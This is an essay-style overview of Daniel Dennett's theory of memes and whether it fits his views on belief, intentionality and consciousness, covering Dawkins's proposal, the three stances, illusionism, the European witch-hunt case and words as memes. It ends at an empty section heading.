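# Daniel Dennett on memes, and whether they fit his views of mind and consciousness

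## Dennett's theory of mind and the idea of the meme

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher of mind who taught at Tufts University. Bayne (2024), in *The stories of Daniel Dennett*, describes his central problem as how much of the everyday picture of the mind, with its selves, beliefs, free will and conscious experience, survives alongside the scientific one. From 1989 Dennett also defended a theory of culture in which words, tunes, techniques and ideas are memes, which people pass on by copying one another rather than through their genes. According to this theory, memes evolve by natural selection because people copy some more than others, and human minds consist largely of memes.

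Dennett's work on the mind and his work on memes do not obviously fit together. His philosophy of mind tended to be deflationary. He took beliefs to be patterns that an interpreter finds in behaviour, and he denied that experiences have the private felt qualities philosophers ascribe to them. Yet in his theory of culture he treated ideas as items with ancestors, copies and histories of their own. The theory of culture began with the zoologist Richard Dawkins.

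### Dawkins's proposal

In the first ten chapters of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) discussed the gene as the thing that natural selection preserves or removes. Genes have this role because they are replicators, which are things that give rise to copies and whose own features affect how many copies there will be. In the eleventh chapter, he argued that this reasoning does not depend on DNA. Any replicator would tend to start an evolution of its own under the right conditions, and he thought that one had recently appeared in human culture. He called it the "meme", which rhymes with "cream", shortening "mimeme", from a Greek root for imitation, so that it would sound like "gene". His examples were tunes, ideas, catch-phrases, clothes fashions, and ways of making pots or building arches.

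Memes replicate by imitation, in a broad sense of the word. A scientist who hears a good idea mentions it to colleagues and students and puts it in lectures and articles. If they take it up, there are soon copies in many brains. Dawkins thought this happened in other animals too, and described P. F. Jenkins's study of the saddleback, a bird of the islands off New Zealand. The males on one island shared a pool of about nine songs, which young males learned from neighbours rather than inheriting from their fathers. Occasionally a bird miscopied an old song, and other birds then copied the new version accurately for years.

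Dawkins suggested that memes compete mainly for time and attention in human brains, and also for column-inches, broadcasting time and library shelves. He expected successful memes to have the same qualities as successful genes: long life, many copies and accurate copying. He admitted to being "on shaky ground" about accuracy, because people usually change an idea when they pass it on.

Dawkins's most challenging claim about memes was that a cultural trait may have evolved as it did "simply because it is advantageous to itself". Biologists who explained religion or ritual had usually looked for an advantage to the people who practised it, or to their genes. His example was celibacy. A gene for celibacy would normally die out, but a habit of celibacy among priests could spread if unmarried priests had more time and attention for influencing the boys who will become the next priests. The habit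 would then persist because it helped its own transmission, whatever its effect on anyone's reproduction. Dawkins called such memes "selfish" in the same sense as genes. Neither has purposes, and the language of purpose is shorthand for the fact that replicators with certain effects become common.

It is less clear how literally Dawkins meant all this. He quoted with approval a colleague, N. K. Humphrey, who held that memes are living structures "not just metaphorically but technically", and that an idea planted in someone's mind parasitises the brain as a virus parasitises a cell. But he also wrote that he was using the gene only as an analogy. In notes to the 1989 edition of The Selfish Gene, he called his designs on human culture "modest almost to vanishing point". He had wanted to show that genes are not the only possible replicators, and he was not sure that culture meets the conditions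 for Darwinian evolution.

### Dennett's writings on memes

Dennett was much less cautious. In October 1989 he gave the Mandel Lecture to the American Society for Aesthetics in New York, which he published as *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination* (1990). The lecture series asks whether art promotes human evolution. Dennett took "art" to cover all human invention and answered that it literally does. He held that cultural evolution obeys the laws of natural selection exactly, rather than merely resembling it. He described memes as "roughly, ideas" of a complex and memorable kind, such as the wheel, the vendetta, the calendar, chess, the *Odyssey* and perspective drawing. He left out what the older empiricist philosophers called simple ideas, such as the idea of red or of hot.

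Dennett made two claims that went well beyond Dawkins's chapter. The first was that a human mind is itself an artefact, created when memes restructure a brain and make it a better habitat for more memes. The second followed from the first and was an objection to Dawkins, who had ended his book with the hope that people, alone among living things, can rebel against their genes and memes. Dennett argued that there is no independent "we" to rebel, because earlier memes have already helped to make each person who they are.

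Dennett also noticed that Dawkins had been retreating, and he blamed the meme's poor reception on scholars in the humanities who rejected anything that suggested sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour. That is not enough to explain it, because Dawkins had himself since given reasons for doubt, including that people copy ideas imprecisely and that ideas, unlike genes, blend. Dennett quoted these reasons and called them "interesting but inessential", but did not argue the point in the lecture.

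Dennett developed the theory further in three books. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he applied it to experience, writing that human consciousness is itself "a huge complex of memes", or more exactly of the effects of memes in brains (quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Dennett (1992) quotes*, 2009). *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) made memes part of a general argument that natural selection is an algorithm, a mechanical procedure that gives the same kind of result in any material that can carry it out. *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), his last full treatment of the theory, used words as the leading example of memes.

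In *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, a short summary of that last book, Dennett (2018) claimed that words spread like viruses, almost unnoticed by their hosts, and were neither invented by clever people nor adopted because people saw their use. He called the general point "competence without comprehension", meaning that a creature can do something well without understanding why it works. He also quietly changed his definition of memes, from roughly ideas in 1990 to "ways of doing things" that people pick up through perception or from one another, not as instincts. An idea is always about something, but a way of tying a knot need not be, so a theory of meaning has less to explain under the later definition.

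### Intentionality and the three stances

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, not the property of being done on purpose. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) explain in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Aboutness differs from ordinary relations such as sitting next to someone. Nobody can sit next to a person who does not exist, yet people have believed in Poseidon. And if Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone sitting next to Jones is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, but someone can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is.

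Sentences, maps and pictures, like thoughts, are about things. Many philosophers hold that they get this property from the people who use them, and that only minds have it originally. Dennett rejected this distinction. He held that the meaning of a brain state is no more original than the meaning of a machine state, so his best-known account of belief starts with a machine.

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a person playing against a chess computer might predict the computer's next move. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances. Suppose the person has carelessly left a queen undefended.

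From the physical stance, the opponent would predict the machine's reply by applying the laws of nature to the physical state of every component. This would work in principle, but it would take an absurd amount of labour. People use the physical stance mostly for breakdowns, as when they predict that the computer will do nothing because it is unplugged.

From the design stance, the opponent needs only the program to predict the move. The opponent follows the program's instructions step by step, assuming that each part works as designed, whatever it is made of. The prediction fails when something malfunctions.

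From the intentional stance, the human player ignores the computer's wiring and program and treats it as a rational player. The human assumes that it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules and the position, and so predicts that it will make the sensible move, which is to take the queen. This prediction is riskier than those from the other two stances. It fails if the machine malfunctions, if the programmer has done poor work, or if the human is too weak a player to see the best move. Dennett defended the intentional stance on practical grounds, because he thought that even in 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, and only the intentional stance was still manageable.

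Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour someone can, at least sometimes, predict in this way. People, dogs and mice qualify along with the computer. He added that the stance should work on creatures on a distant planet, provided that natural selection had shaped them, because selection favours creatures that respond appropriately to their surroundings. This argument, written five years before Dawkins introduced the meme, already ties the attribution of beliefs and goals to the products of selection, which include memes in the later theory.

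### What Dennett denied and what he did not

The stances fit well with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, the belief that it is raining is the state that rain on the window tends to cause and that tends to make whoever has it reach for an umbrella. Neurons could realise such a state, and in principle so could circuits. Dennett was a functionalist in this broad sense. He wrote in 1971 that the success of the intentional stance does not depend on what a system is made of, and in 2018 that the role of neurons is computational.

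Eliminativism is the view that some supposed kind of mental thing does not exist. A philosopher can be an eliminativist about one kind and not another, but writers often apply the label to Dennett without saying which they mean. The best-known eliminativists about belief, Paul and Patricia Churchland, expected brain science to discard beliefs and desires as it has discarded other mistaken theories. Jerry Fodor, at the opposite end, held that beliefs are sentences in a "language of thought" in the brain. Dennett was not an eliminativist about belief. In *Real Patterns*, he placed himself between the Churchlands and Fodor and called his position "mild realism" (Dennett, 1991). He held that beliefs are real in the way patterns are real, whether or not each belief corresponds to something in the brain.

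In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) argued against qualia, the felt qualities that experiences are said to have, such as the look of a glass of milk at sunset. Philosophers had traditionally credited qualia with four features: no description can convey them, they belong to the experience in itself and not through its relations to anything else, nobody else can inspect them, and the person having the experience knows them directly. Dennett argued that nothing has these features. He said he did not deny that conscious experience is real, and he granted that experiences have properties that make them the experiences they are.

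This kind of view is called illusionism. Philosophers use "phenomenal consciousness" for experience itself, what it is like to see, hear or feel, and illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness, as philosophers describe it, only seems to exist. They accept that people see colours and suffer toothache, and that these episodes seem to involve something private and indescribable. They want to explain why the episodes seem this way. Dennett's explanation, in his later work, was that consciousness is a "user illusion", a simplified picture of the brain's activity that helps the brain's owner as the icons on a screen help someone who knows nothing about the electronics.

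Several of Dennett's own statements seem to support the harsher label. In the 1988 article he recommended declaring "that there simply are no qualia at all". In *Consciousness Explained* he reasoned that a computer that compares two shades of red has no qualia, that people compare them in essentially the same way, and that people therefore have none either. In the same book he wrote "We're all zombies", though he added in a footnote that it would be dishonest to quote the line out of context. Zombies, in philosophy, are imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experience. He went further in a 1978 paper, where, according to Bayne, he argued that no computer can feel pain because the ordinary concept of pain is too confused to refer to anything.

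The philosopher Galen Strawson called Dennett a "consciousness denier". In their 2018 exchange, *‘Magic, Illusions, and Zombies’*, Dennett replied that he denied conscious experience only "in the sense that Strawson insists upon", which involves direct acquaintance with qualia. Another critic, in Scientific American's *Is Consciousness Real?*, conceded that Dennett never flatly said that consciousness does not exist, but concluded that he seemed to be advocating eliminative materialism.

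The texts favor Dennett in this dispute about the label, but by less than his defenders suggest. Bayne presents him as rejecting philosophers' interpretation of everyday thought while leaving everyday thought largely intact. But in the 1988 article, Dennett said he wanted to overthrow an idea that seems obvious to lay people as well as to scientists and philosophers, and that the everyday notion behind the technical ones is itself "thoroughly confused". Readers who take that everyday notion to be simply the notion of experience will think he is denying experience, whatever he went on to grant.

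### Five questions about the fit

Put beside the theory of memes, these views of belief and consciousness raise a suspicion of inconsistency. It divides into five questions.

1. Can someone who deflates beliefs be a realist about ideas? One person's belief in hell is, for Dennett, a pattern in what that person says and does. The idea of hell, as a meme, has copies and ancestors and spreads at some rate.

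2. Can memes be identified without a prior account of meaning? Two performances of a tune can match note for note, but two people may explain Darwin's theory without a sentence in common. Dawkins said that the meme in such a case is whatever is shared by all the brains that understand the theory, and understanding is one of the things a theory of mind has to explain.

3. If minds are made of memes, who selects memes? Dennett allowed in 1990 that people keep many memes because they value them. He also held that memes had already formed the people who do the valuing.

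4. Can consciousness be made of memes? Dennett dated the first great wave of memes to the beginnings of spoken language, only tens of thousands of years ago, and the simple idea of red, which he did not count as a meme, is close to the philosophers' favourite example of a conscious quality.

5. Can memes produce an illusion of consciousness? This could be so even if consciousness is not made of memes, since a culture might teach its members to misdescribe experiences that they would have had in any case. Dennett wrote in 2018 that the user illusion "has evolved", and both genes and memes evolve.

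## How natural selection is supposed to work on ideas

All five questions take it for granted that ideas evolve by natural selection. Dennett's case for this starts from a definition rather than from evidence about culture. In the 1989 lecture, Dennett stated that evolution by natural selection occurs wherever three conditions hold:

- *Variation*: there is a continuing supply of different elements.
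- *Replication*: the elements can give rise to copies of themselves.
- *Differential fitness*: some elements leave more copies than others in a given time, depending on how their features interact with their surroundings.

The definition comes from biology, but it does not mention DNA, nutrition or even life, so it can also apply to Dawkins's replicators in culture. For example, people tell the same joke in different versions, repeat jokes they have heard, and repeat some versions more often because those are shorter or funnier. If this is right, jokes literally evolve by natural selection, whether or not they resemble genes in any other way.

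The condition about fitness requires that an item spread because of its own features. A surname can become common because one family happened to have many sons, even though nothing about the name helped it spread. Biologists call this drift, not selection. Anyone who explains the spread of an idea by selection therefore has to say which feature of the idea led people to copy it, and in what surroundings.

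The definition also doesn't specify what the elements are. Dennett's rule is that the units of culture are the smallest elements that replicate reliably and in large numbers. The notes D, F sharp and A are therefore not a meme, but the theme of the slow movement of Beethoven's Seventh Symphony is. Dennett did not explain the difference, but the three notes form an ordinary chord, and composers who use it are not copying it from one particular piece. Someone who hums the Beethoven theme has copied the whole theme from a performance. Being short does not disqualify the chord, since Dennett's list of memes includes the three-word slogan "read my lips". It is harder to say how reliable the copying has to be, especially for ideas that people put into their own words.

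Memes also need physical carriers, such as books, pictures and spoken sayings, which Dennett calls their vehicles. If all of a meme's vehicles are destroyed, the meme is extinct, and a person who later hits on the same idea starts a new line of descent. Plato's dialogues have survived because people made copies of copies, though the early manuscripts turned to dust long ago. But a meme also has to pass through a human mind at some stage. A few thousand copies of a new book can disappear within a few years if nobody takes up its ideas. A pigeon in New York meets about as many words and pictures as a human New Yorker does, and no meme spreads as a result.

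### Who benefits

In *Memes*, Dennett (1998) made "Cui bono?", Latin for "who benefits?", the main question to ask about any trait that looks useful. Lawyers ask the same question when they look for the person behind a crime. A benefit explains why a trait exists only if the benefit produces more copies of some replicator, and that replicator may not be the obvious one.

Dennett's example is an ant that laboriously climbs a stalk of grass. The climb does the ant no good. A parasitic worm, the lancet fluke, has invaded the ant's brain. The fluke has to get inside a sheep to reproduce, and a passing sheep is more likely to swallow an ant at the top of a stalk, so the climbing helps the fluke reproduce. Neither the fluke nor the ant knows this. Dennett calls a reason of this kind, which selection has acted on although nobody ever thought of it, a free-floating rationale.

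Historians and anthropologists, according to Dennett, usually treat culture as a stock of goods that people own, look after and trade. On this view, if Coca-Cola bottles spread around the world, either people want Coke or advertisers have fooled them and benefit from it. In *The Evolution of Culture*, Dennett (1999) accepted that this approach explains a great deal, but objected that it always assumes a human beneficiary. He wanted researchers to take seriously Dawkins's suggestion that a practice can persist because it helps its own transmission, even if the people who carry it on are indifferent or opposed to it. He presented this as a point of view from which to compare explanations, not as a bold empirical claim.

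Biologists sort organisms that live in or on a host into three groups. Parasites lower the host's fitness, commensals do not affect it, and mutualists raise it. Dennett expected to find memes of all three kinds, with no sharp boundaries between them. In the 1989 lecture he had counted writing, calendars and education among the memes that are good for people, and anti-Semitism and the hijacking of airliners among the pernicious ones. He also admitted to catching himself humming "It Takes Two to Tango", a tune he had never chosen and did not like.

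This classification is ambiguous about what counts as harm to the host. In biology, a parasite leaves its host with fewer descendants. By that standard, the idea of contraception could be a parasite if a couple learn about it and decide to have one child, but it has not obviously harmed them. In *Parasites of the Mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) therefore rejected the biological standard as too permissive and reserved the term for certain systems of false belief that subvert the interests of the people who hold them. Dennett was less definite. He allowed that the same meme can fall into different groups depending on whose preferences set the standard, so that what one person considers connoisseurship another may consider an "addiction to trash".

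Dennett explained how memes could escape the influence of genes. Natural selection gave people a liking for sweet things, which once guided them to good food. Recipes, plantations and trade routes grew up around that liking, and Dennett thought that their net effect on human reproduction had probably been bad. People can want sugar without believing that it will help them have more children. One preference can also lead to another. In his example, a woman's sweet tooth leads her to buy a cookbook, which leads to a cookery course, a student protest about the course, a campaign for educational reform and finally a law degree. The biologist E. O. Wilson had written that genes hold culture on a leash. Dennett replied that genes are more like a launching pad, from which culture can get almost anywhere.

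An invented example shows how a meme can spread while harming its hosts. Suppose that people must leave 1.0 children each to keep the population level, and that the hosts of a certain meme leave only 0.9. All of their children inherit the meme, and each host also converts 0.3 outsiders per generation. For every 100 hosts there will be 90 children and 30 converts in the next generation. The number of hosts therefore grows by a factor of

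0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2

in each generation. Over ten generations this comes to 1.2 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 6.2, so a meme that starts with 1% of the population ends with about 6%. The calculation ignores saturation, which is the growing difficulty of finding outsiders to convert.

Without any converts, the same meme would shrink to about a third of its original numbers over the ten generations. It needs only slightly more than 0.1 converts per host to grow. A helpful meme whose hosts leave 1.1 children each, but which passes only from parents to children, would grow 2.6-fold in the same time, less than the harmful meme grows with its converts. The arithmetic is sound, and is the same as for an infectious disease. But it takes the conversion rate as given, and a theory of culture has to explain why people convert.

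### True ideas and good replicators

The ordinary explanation of why people adopt an idea is that they think it is true, beautiful, or useful. In the 1989 lecture, Dennett pointed out that people hardly regard this as an explanation, because "People believed X because they deemed it true" sounds like a truism. Only the exceptions seem to need explaining, when people reject a truth or embrace a falsehood. He compared this to a change in physics. Aristotle's followers thought that something must keep pushing a moving object, while Newton held that only departures from steady motion in a straight line need explaining.

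The meme's-eye view has its own truism, that X spread because it was a good replicator. This applies equally to a proof in geometry and to a chain letter. For most ideas, the two truisms lead to the same result. People could not have survived if they had chosen their ideas no better than chance, so they mostly copy the ideas that help them. In such cases, talk of replicators adds nothing. Dennett concluded that the theory deserves acceptance only if it better explains the cases where the two truisms lead to different results.

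Dennett's examples include chain letters that warn of the terrible fate of people who broke the chain, a warning that gets the letters copied. A conspiracy theory comes with an answer to the complaint that there is no evidence for it, which is that the lack of evidence shows how powerful the conspirators are. Religious faith discourages criticism that might count against it. The idea of free speech, which Dennett plainly valued, also disarms those who would suppress it. Some good things, however, fail to spread. Dennett thought that a fine march by Arthur Sullivan would be popular at weddings if people did not immediately remember its title, "Behold the Lord High Executioner".

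The chain letter fits Dennett's purpose well, because someone can pass it on out of nervousness without believing it. The conspiracy theory is a harder case, because those who accept it think it is true, and its answer to the lack of evidence helps persuade them. The ordinary explanation therefore still holds for each believer. A theory of memes can also explain why the conspiracy theories in circulation have such convenient answers. If people once told many versions, and the versions without an answer died out when someone objected, then selection has shaped the theory even though every believer was simply persuaded. Dennett offered no data showing that this had happened.

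### Lamarckian inheritance and mixed lineages

Such cases count in favour of natural selection only if culture changes in the right way, and one objection is that it does not. Critics often call cultural evolution Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built up at the forge, because an animal's reproductive cells are separate from the rest of its body and changes in the body normally do not reach them. But a cook who improves a recipe passes on the improved version.

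Dennett replied in 1998 that this barrier exists only in many-celled organisms. A virus is little more than a strand of genetic material, with no separate body whose acquired features could be kept out of it. Biologists call a change to the strand a mutation only if it gets copied. They still explain the evolution of viruses by natural selection, and Dennett thought they could treat memes the same way.

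The other standard objection is that cultural traditions constantly borrow from each other, as when a language takes words from an unrelated one, whereas biological lineages stay separate once they split. After reptiles and mammals separated, for example, an innovation among reptiles could not pass to mammals. Dennett answered that bacteria also exchange genes across lineages, so freely that the lineages are hard to tell apart. Most evolution on Earth has taken place among such microorganisms. He added, teasingly, that critics never complain that ideas fail to reproduce sexually, although that is just as true and just as irrelevant.

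In a note to the 1999 essay, Dennett considered the further difference that people pass on habits by many routes rather than through a single medium. He had no real organism to cite here, but he argued that one can easily imagine a virus-like creature with two ways of reaching new hosts, and that if there could be two, there could be a hundred.

These replies defeat the claim that Darwinian evolution requires a separate line of reproductive cells, or a family tree whose branches never rejoin. They do not address another objection that people often express with the word "Lamarckian", which is that the cook changes the recipe on purpose, to improve it, whereas mutations in a virus are not aimed at anything. Dennett answers that deliberate human choice is itself one of the forces of selection. This answer depends on his account of the people who do the choosing.

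His replies also have a drawback, which is that each one broadens the idea of natural selection. *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* broadened it further, and *Mental Evolution*, a 2017 review of that book, objected that Dennett had let nearly every interesting feature of natural selection vary. The reviewer thought this left room for philosophical innovation but sometimes made the theory's empirical content hard to identify. The best way to answer such a complaint is to explain something in detail.

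### The European witch persecutions

The most developed attempt is a study of witch-hunting. European courts put tens of thousands of people to death for witchcraft between about 1430 and 1750. The philosopher Mary Midgley had used this example to argue against memes. She held that only an investigation of human motives could explain the persecutions, and that memes explained nothing. In *'Viral' Hunts?*, Hofhuis and Boudry (2019) took up her example and came to the opposite conclusion. They relied on historians' published research on the trials and offered no statistical test.

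From the fifteenth century, several older fears came together in a new concept of witchcraft, in which witches had made a pact with the Devil, who gave them the power to ruin harvests and kill livestock. They were said to meet at night in large gatherings called sabbats, and to be able to fly there from far away. Because the crime was secret and exceptional, judges could set aside the usual limits on torture.

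Together, these beliefs kept producing new suspects. A hailstorm gave people a reason to look for a witch, and torture produced a confession. Interrogators assumed that anyone who had attended a sabbat had seen others there, so they demanded names. Since witches were believed to fly, the people named could live in distant towns. The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought the system was too well designed to be an accident and concluded that the rich had used it to deflect the anger of the poor. Other scholars proposed that men used the trials to keep women in their place, that persecutors wanted their victims' money, or that the hunts relieved tensions and so strengthened communities.

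Hofhuis and Boudry rejected all of these explanations, as most specialists now do. The surviving documents show sincere fear and no hidden plan. Outbreaks were erratic. About a quarter of the victims were men, women were often among the accusers, and members of the elite accused one another. Trials were expensive, and the persecutors rarely got the property of the dead. The large hunts tore communities apart. The hunts seemed designed, though no one had designed them or gained much from them.

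Their own explanation focuses on the witch hunts in and around Trier, in western Germany, around 1590. In earlier trials, interrogators had usually been satisfied with up to 20 names from each suspect, but one suspect at Trier named 60. The courts accepted the testimony of a boy who described his visits to the sabbat. They burned hundreds of people, including Dietrich Flade, the head of the university, who had supervised witch trials.

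The hunts were a disaster for Trier, which never repeated them on that scale. But pamphlets and sermons spread the sensational story, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part, wrote a widely used guide to prosecuting witches. Later hunts in Ellwangen, Bamberg, Eichstätt and Würzburg relied on the same ideas of huge sabbats, child witnesses and weak standards of proof. *A witchcraft triangle*, a historical essay, traces the same demonological ideas to North Berwick in Scotland about ten years after Trier, and to Vardø in the far north of Norway about thirty years later.

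People in different places held different beliefs about witches. In Holland, for example, people thought the sabbat was at most a modest dance with a few witches, and a persecution there rarely led to more than a few executions. Small trials attracted little attention. Beliefs that happened to produce large trials spread to other towns through the publicity from those trials. After many rounds, the beliefs in circulation were those best at producing large hunts, though nobody had to intend this.

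Heinrich Kramer's career supports the last point. A Dominican friar, he devoted much of his life to hunting witches, and in 1487 he published a manual, the *Hammer of Witches*, to persuade others to do the same. He is the strongest candidate for a deliberate designer. Yet he mentioned the sabbat only in passing, although belief in it later did more than any other belief to increase the number of people accused. His book was also followed by a long lull in persecutions. Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that he did not see how useful the sabbat would be.

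This is a better explanation than hidden plans, and it does not leave out motives, as Midgley feared it would. The persecutors acted because they believed in witches. Selection is meant to explain why the beliefs they had inherited were so well suited to producing more trials. The weak point is the evidence that selection shaped those beliefs. Hofhuis and Boudry describe only a handful of major hunts between the 1560s and the 1630s, which allows few rounds of selection to produce such an intricate result. Their claim that Trier would have had smaller trials with different beliefs is plausible, but it is a thought experiment, and Holland differed from western Germany in more than its beliefs about sabbats.

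Hofhuis and Boudry also considered two other evolutionary explanations, group selection and drift. Some theorists argue that customs that look harmful survive because they help whole groups outcompete others. That is unlikely here, because the great witch hunts weakened the towns where they happened and ended too quickly. Hofhuis and Boudry rejected drift because they thought the beliefs were too well adapted to have spread by chance. This argument is weaker, since whether the beliefs are adapted is what is in dispute.

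In *Witch Trials*, Leeson and Russ (2017) offer a rival explanation in which people did benefit from the trials. They argue that the Catholic and Protestant churches were competing for followers, and that prosecutors used the trials to advertise their church's power to protect people from Satan. They assembled records of more than 43,000 people tried in 21 countries and of more than 400 battles between Catholics and Protestants, and found that trials were more intense where the religious contest was more intense. Weather, income and the strength of the state mattered little by comparison. Hofhuis and Boudry's observation that Catholics often persecuted Catholics does not refute this explanation, because a church could advertise to wavering believers without prosecuting members of the rival church. Leeson and Russ attribute the decline of the trials to the treaty of 1648, which fixed the religious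 map of much of Europe and left the churches with less to compete for, whereas Hofhuis and Boudry think the worst hunts provoked so much resistance that communities became, in effect, immune.

Doten‑Snitker and Pfaff (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, studied how witch-hunting spread across 553 cities. They found that a city was more likely to hold its first trial if there had been trials nearby, or if it had strong trading links with well-connected cities. Kramer's book mattered more in their results than Hofhuis and Boudry's account suggests. The odds of a first trial rose by about 30% when the number of editions printed in the previous ten years went from about one to about three, although distance from the printing towns made no difference. Their results on religious conflict were mixed.

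These results support the claim that towns copied witch-hunting from one another, which any theory of memes requires. They do not show that some versions of the beliefs outcompeted others. Doten‑Snitker and Pfaff explain the spread as ordinary persuasion, in which magistrates read a learned and officially endorsed book, saw their neighbours act on it, and became convinced that witches were a real danger. To find out whether selection also shaped the beliefs, someone would have to compare manuals and confessions that differ on points such as the sabbat, and count how often later courts adopted each version, while allowing for religious conflict. Neither study did this. Hofhuis (2024) has since expanded the argument into a book, *The Evolutionary History of Witch-hunting*, which also takes a qualitative approach.

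### A point of view without a science

The witch-hunt example is also an answer to the philosopher Ruth Millikan. She granted that human learning has side effects and mishaps, but saw no reason to think these systematically produce memes with purposes different from those of people or their genes. Boudry and Hofhuis considered this the central challenge, and thought talk of selfish memes was empty unless someone could meet it. Boudry raised the matter again in *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers* (2018), a commentary on *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*.

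Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Boudry*, admitted that he had never answered Millikan explicitly, and returned to the example of the fluke. Selection designed the ant's climb for the fluke's benefit, so the climb is not a mishap of the ant's nervous system. The fluke understands nothing, and Dennett saw no reason why a meme could not evolve to benefit from its host's behavior in the same way. This shows that such a meme is possible, but evidence that any exist has to come from cases like the witch-hunts.

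In the same reply, Dennett conceded that the meme's-eye view is often of almost no use in modern culture, and he accepted Einstein's equation E=mc² as an example. There are vastly more copies of it in the world than of A=bc⁵, a formula Dennett made up, because physicists discovered that Einstein's equation is true and important. Calling the equation a good replicator adds nothing to that explanation.

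Dennett limited this concession. People do not wear T-shirts with Maxwell's equations or Newton's F=ma, and most of those who pass on E=mc² barely know what it means. Physics cannot explain that part of the equation's success. The point is fair, but the equation's brevity and Einstein's fame probably explain it, and a psychologist or sociologist could say so without mentioning memes. Dennett more or less agreed, since he described memetics here as a perspective within those disciplines.

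Boudry had already found the first concession in Dennett's book. In a passage reproduced in the On Memetics blog post *Panmemetics?* (2019), he summarised Dennett as saying that the meme's-eye view "loses traction" as people come to design their culture deliberately. *Panmemetics?* objected to Dennett's idea that culture becomes less Darwinian in the process, since a broad enough Darwinism can include intelligent design by humans. But in his reply to Boudry, Dennett argued that natural selection still governs the products of deliberate design in the end, just as it governs domesticated animals and genetically modified plants. He therefore conceded that the theory is useful less often, but did not withdraw the claim that it is true of all culture.

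He also conceded that a science of memetics is "not something to strive for". He had doubted its scientific standing since at least 1998, when he called Dawkins's original proposal "hardly a theory at all" beside the mathematical models of cultural change that other biologists had developed, though he thought it contained an important idea they had missed. By 2018 little was left of the attempt to found a discipline. The *Journal of Memetics* had started in 1997 and closed in 2005 for lack of papers, as Stuart Ritchie noted in a 2017 review of Dennett's book for The Spectator. Ritchie wondered what a memeticist would do all day, which hypotheses they would test and where they would find their data. Susan Blackmore, one of the best-known advocates of memes, conceded in *Memetics does provide a useful way* that no thriving science of memetics existed. The wider study of cultural evolution has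 meanwhile flourished, and according to Hofhuis and Boudry many of its practitioners have deliberately kept their distance from memes.

Dennett was not troubled by this. He wrote that there is no science of "predatorology", yet biologists still find the concept of a predator valuable. The comparison is apt, but ecologists can identify predators, count what they eat and work out the effect on the prey, and researchers have rarely been able to do the same for memes. To do so, they need items whose copies they can recognise and count, and Dennett thought words were best suited to this.

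## Words as memes: copying, correction and error

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett called words the best example of memes. Philosophers argue over whether concepts and meanings exist, but hardly anyone doubts that words do. People can count them, date their first appearance in writing, and trace their ancestry. English "night" and German "Nacht", for example, descend from the same older word. Dennett argued from the existence of words to the existence of memes, since words are "memes that can be pronounced" (quoted in Grabarczyk, 2019, *Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?*).

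The argument proves less than it seems to, because sceptics about memes already accept that people say "dog". They doubt that copying and selection explain why. Grabarczyk makes this point by comparing memes with genes, which biologists introduced as hidden causes of something they could observe, the resemblance between parents and offspring. In his view, memes are not hidden causes. The term labels words, customs and techniques that everyone already knew about, without explaining how they are transmitted.

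Dennett (2020), in *Comment on "Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?"*, replied that genetics flourished for decades after Mendel before anyone knew the mechanism. That is true, but Mendel's followers could predict the proportions of traits in the next generation of peas, and the theory of memes makes no comparable predictions. Dennett had a better answer for speech, where he could describe how the copying works.

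### Correction to the norm

A phoneme is one of the basic sounds that distinguish words in a language, as p and b distinguish "pat" from "bat" in English. In an interview with Big Think, Dennett put the number of phonemes at 20 to 30, though English has about forty. No two people pronounce a phoneme identically, but listeners automatically sort each sound into one of their language's categories and ignore most of the remaining detail. A child who learns "dog" from her grandfather aims at her own standard d, o and g when she says it, so she does not acquire his hoarse voice.

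This keeps small errors from adding up. Suppose every speaker's vowel misses its target by about the same amount, in a random direction. If each speaker aimed for the exact sound she had heard, then after 20 speakers the vowel would typically be about 4.5 times that amount (the square root of 20) from its starting point. If each speaker instead recognises the vowel and aims at the middle of its category, the twentieth is no further off than the first. Dennett called this digitization and compared it to the copying of DNA, in which a cell inserts one of four standard chemical units at each position and ignores small irregularities in the original.

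Pronunciations still change, but slowly, and Dennett noted that speakers rarely notice or intend the changes. Communities that have been apart for long enough may no longer understand each other. In *Mental Evolution*, his review of Dennett's book, the philosopher Charles Rathkopf treats these shifts as a textbook case of Darwinian change in culture, because they happen by chance and through unreflective imitation.

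*From Typo to Thinko* (Dennett and McKay, 2006) describes how people correct errors when they copy writing. New Savanna's *The Memetic Mind, Not* (2013) quotes these passages at length. A boy called Tommy writes "SePERaTE" on the blackboard. Billy knows the alphabet, so he ignores the mixture of capitals and small letters and writes "seperate", keeping the spelling mistake. Molly also knows how to spell the word, so she writes "separate". Sally corrects a whole phrase, changing "separate butt equal" to "separate but equal", even though "butt" is an English word. Anyone who knows about cooking and copies a recipe that says to beat egg yolks into stiff white cones will change "yolks" to "whites".

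Each of these corrections takes more knowledge than the one before. Dennett and McKay thought this was the main difference from DNA, since the enzymes that repair DNA check individual letters and, as far as anyone knows, don't respond to what a gene is for. The blog New Savanna objects that the higher corrections are less like the copying of genes than like the processes that build an organism from them, and argues that a theory of culture should keep copying and development separate.

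In his 2020 comment, Dennett pointed out that stable sounds also let people pass on messages they do not understand. A receptionist who knows nothing about engines can tell a mechanic that the head gasket has blown, and the mechanic will know what to do. Dennett thought that the meaning of a message often travels accurately only because its sounds do. Whether people also copy the meaning of a word is a separate question. The receptionist does need to know the phonemes of the language. If the message had been in Mandarin, and she spoke none, she would probably have garbled it.

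### How accurate copying has to be

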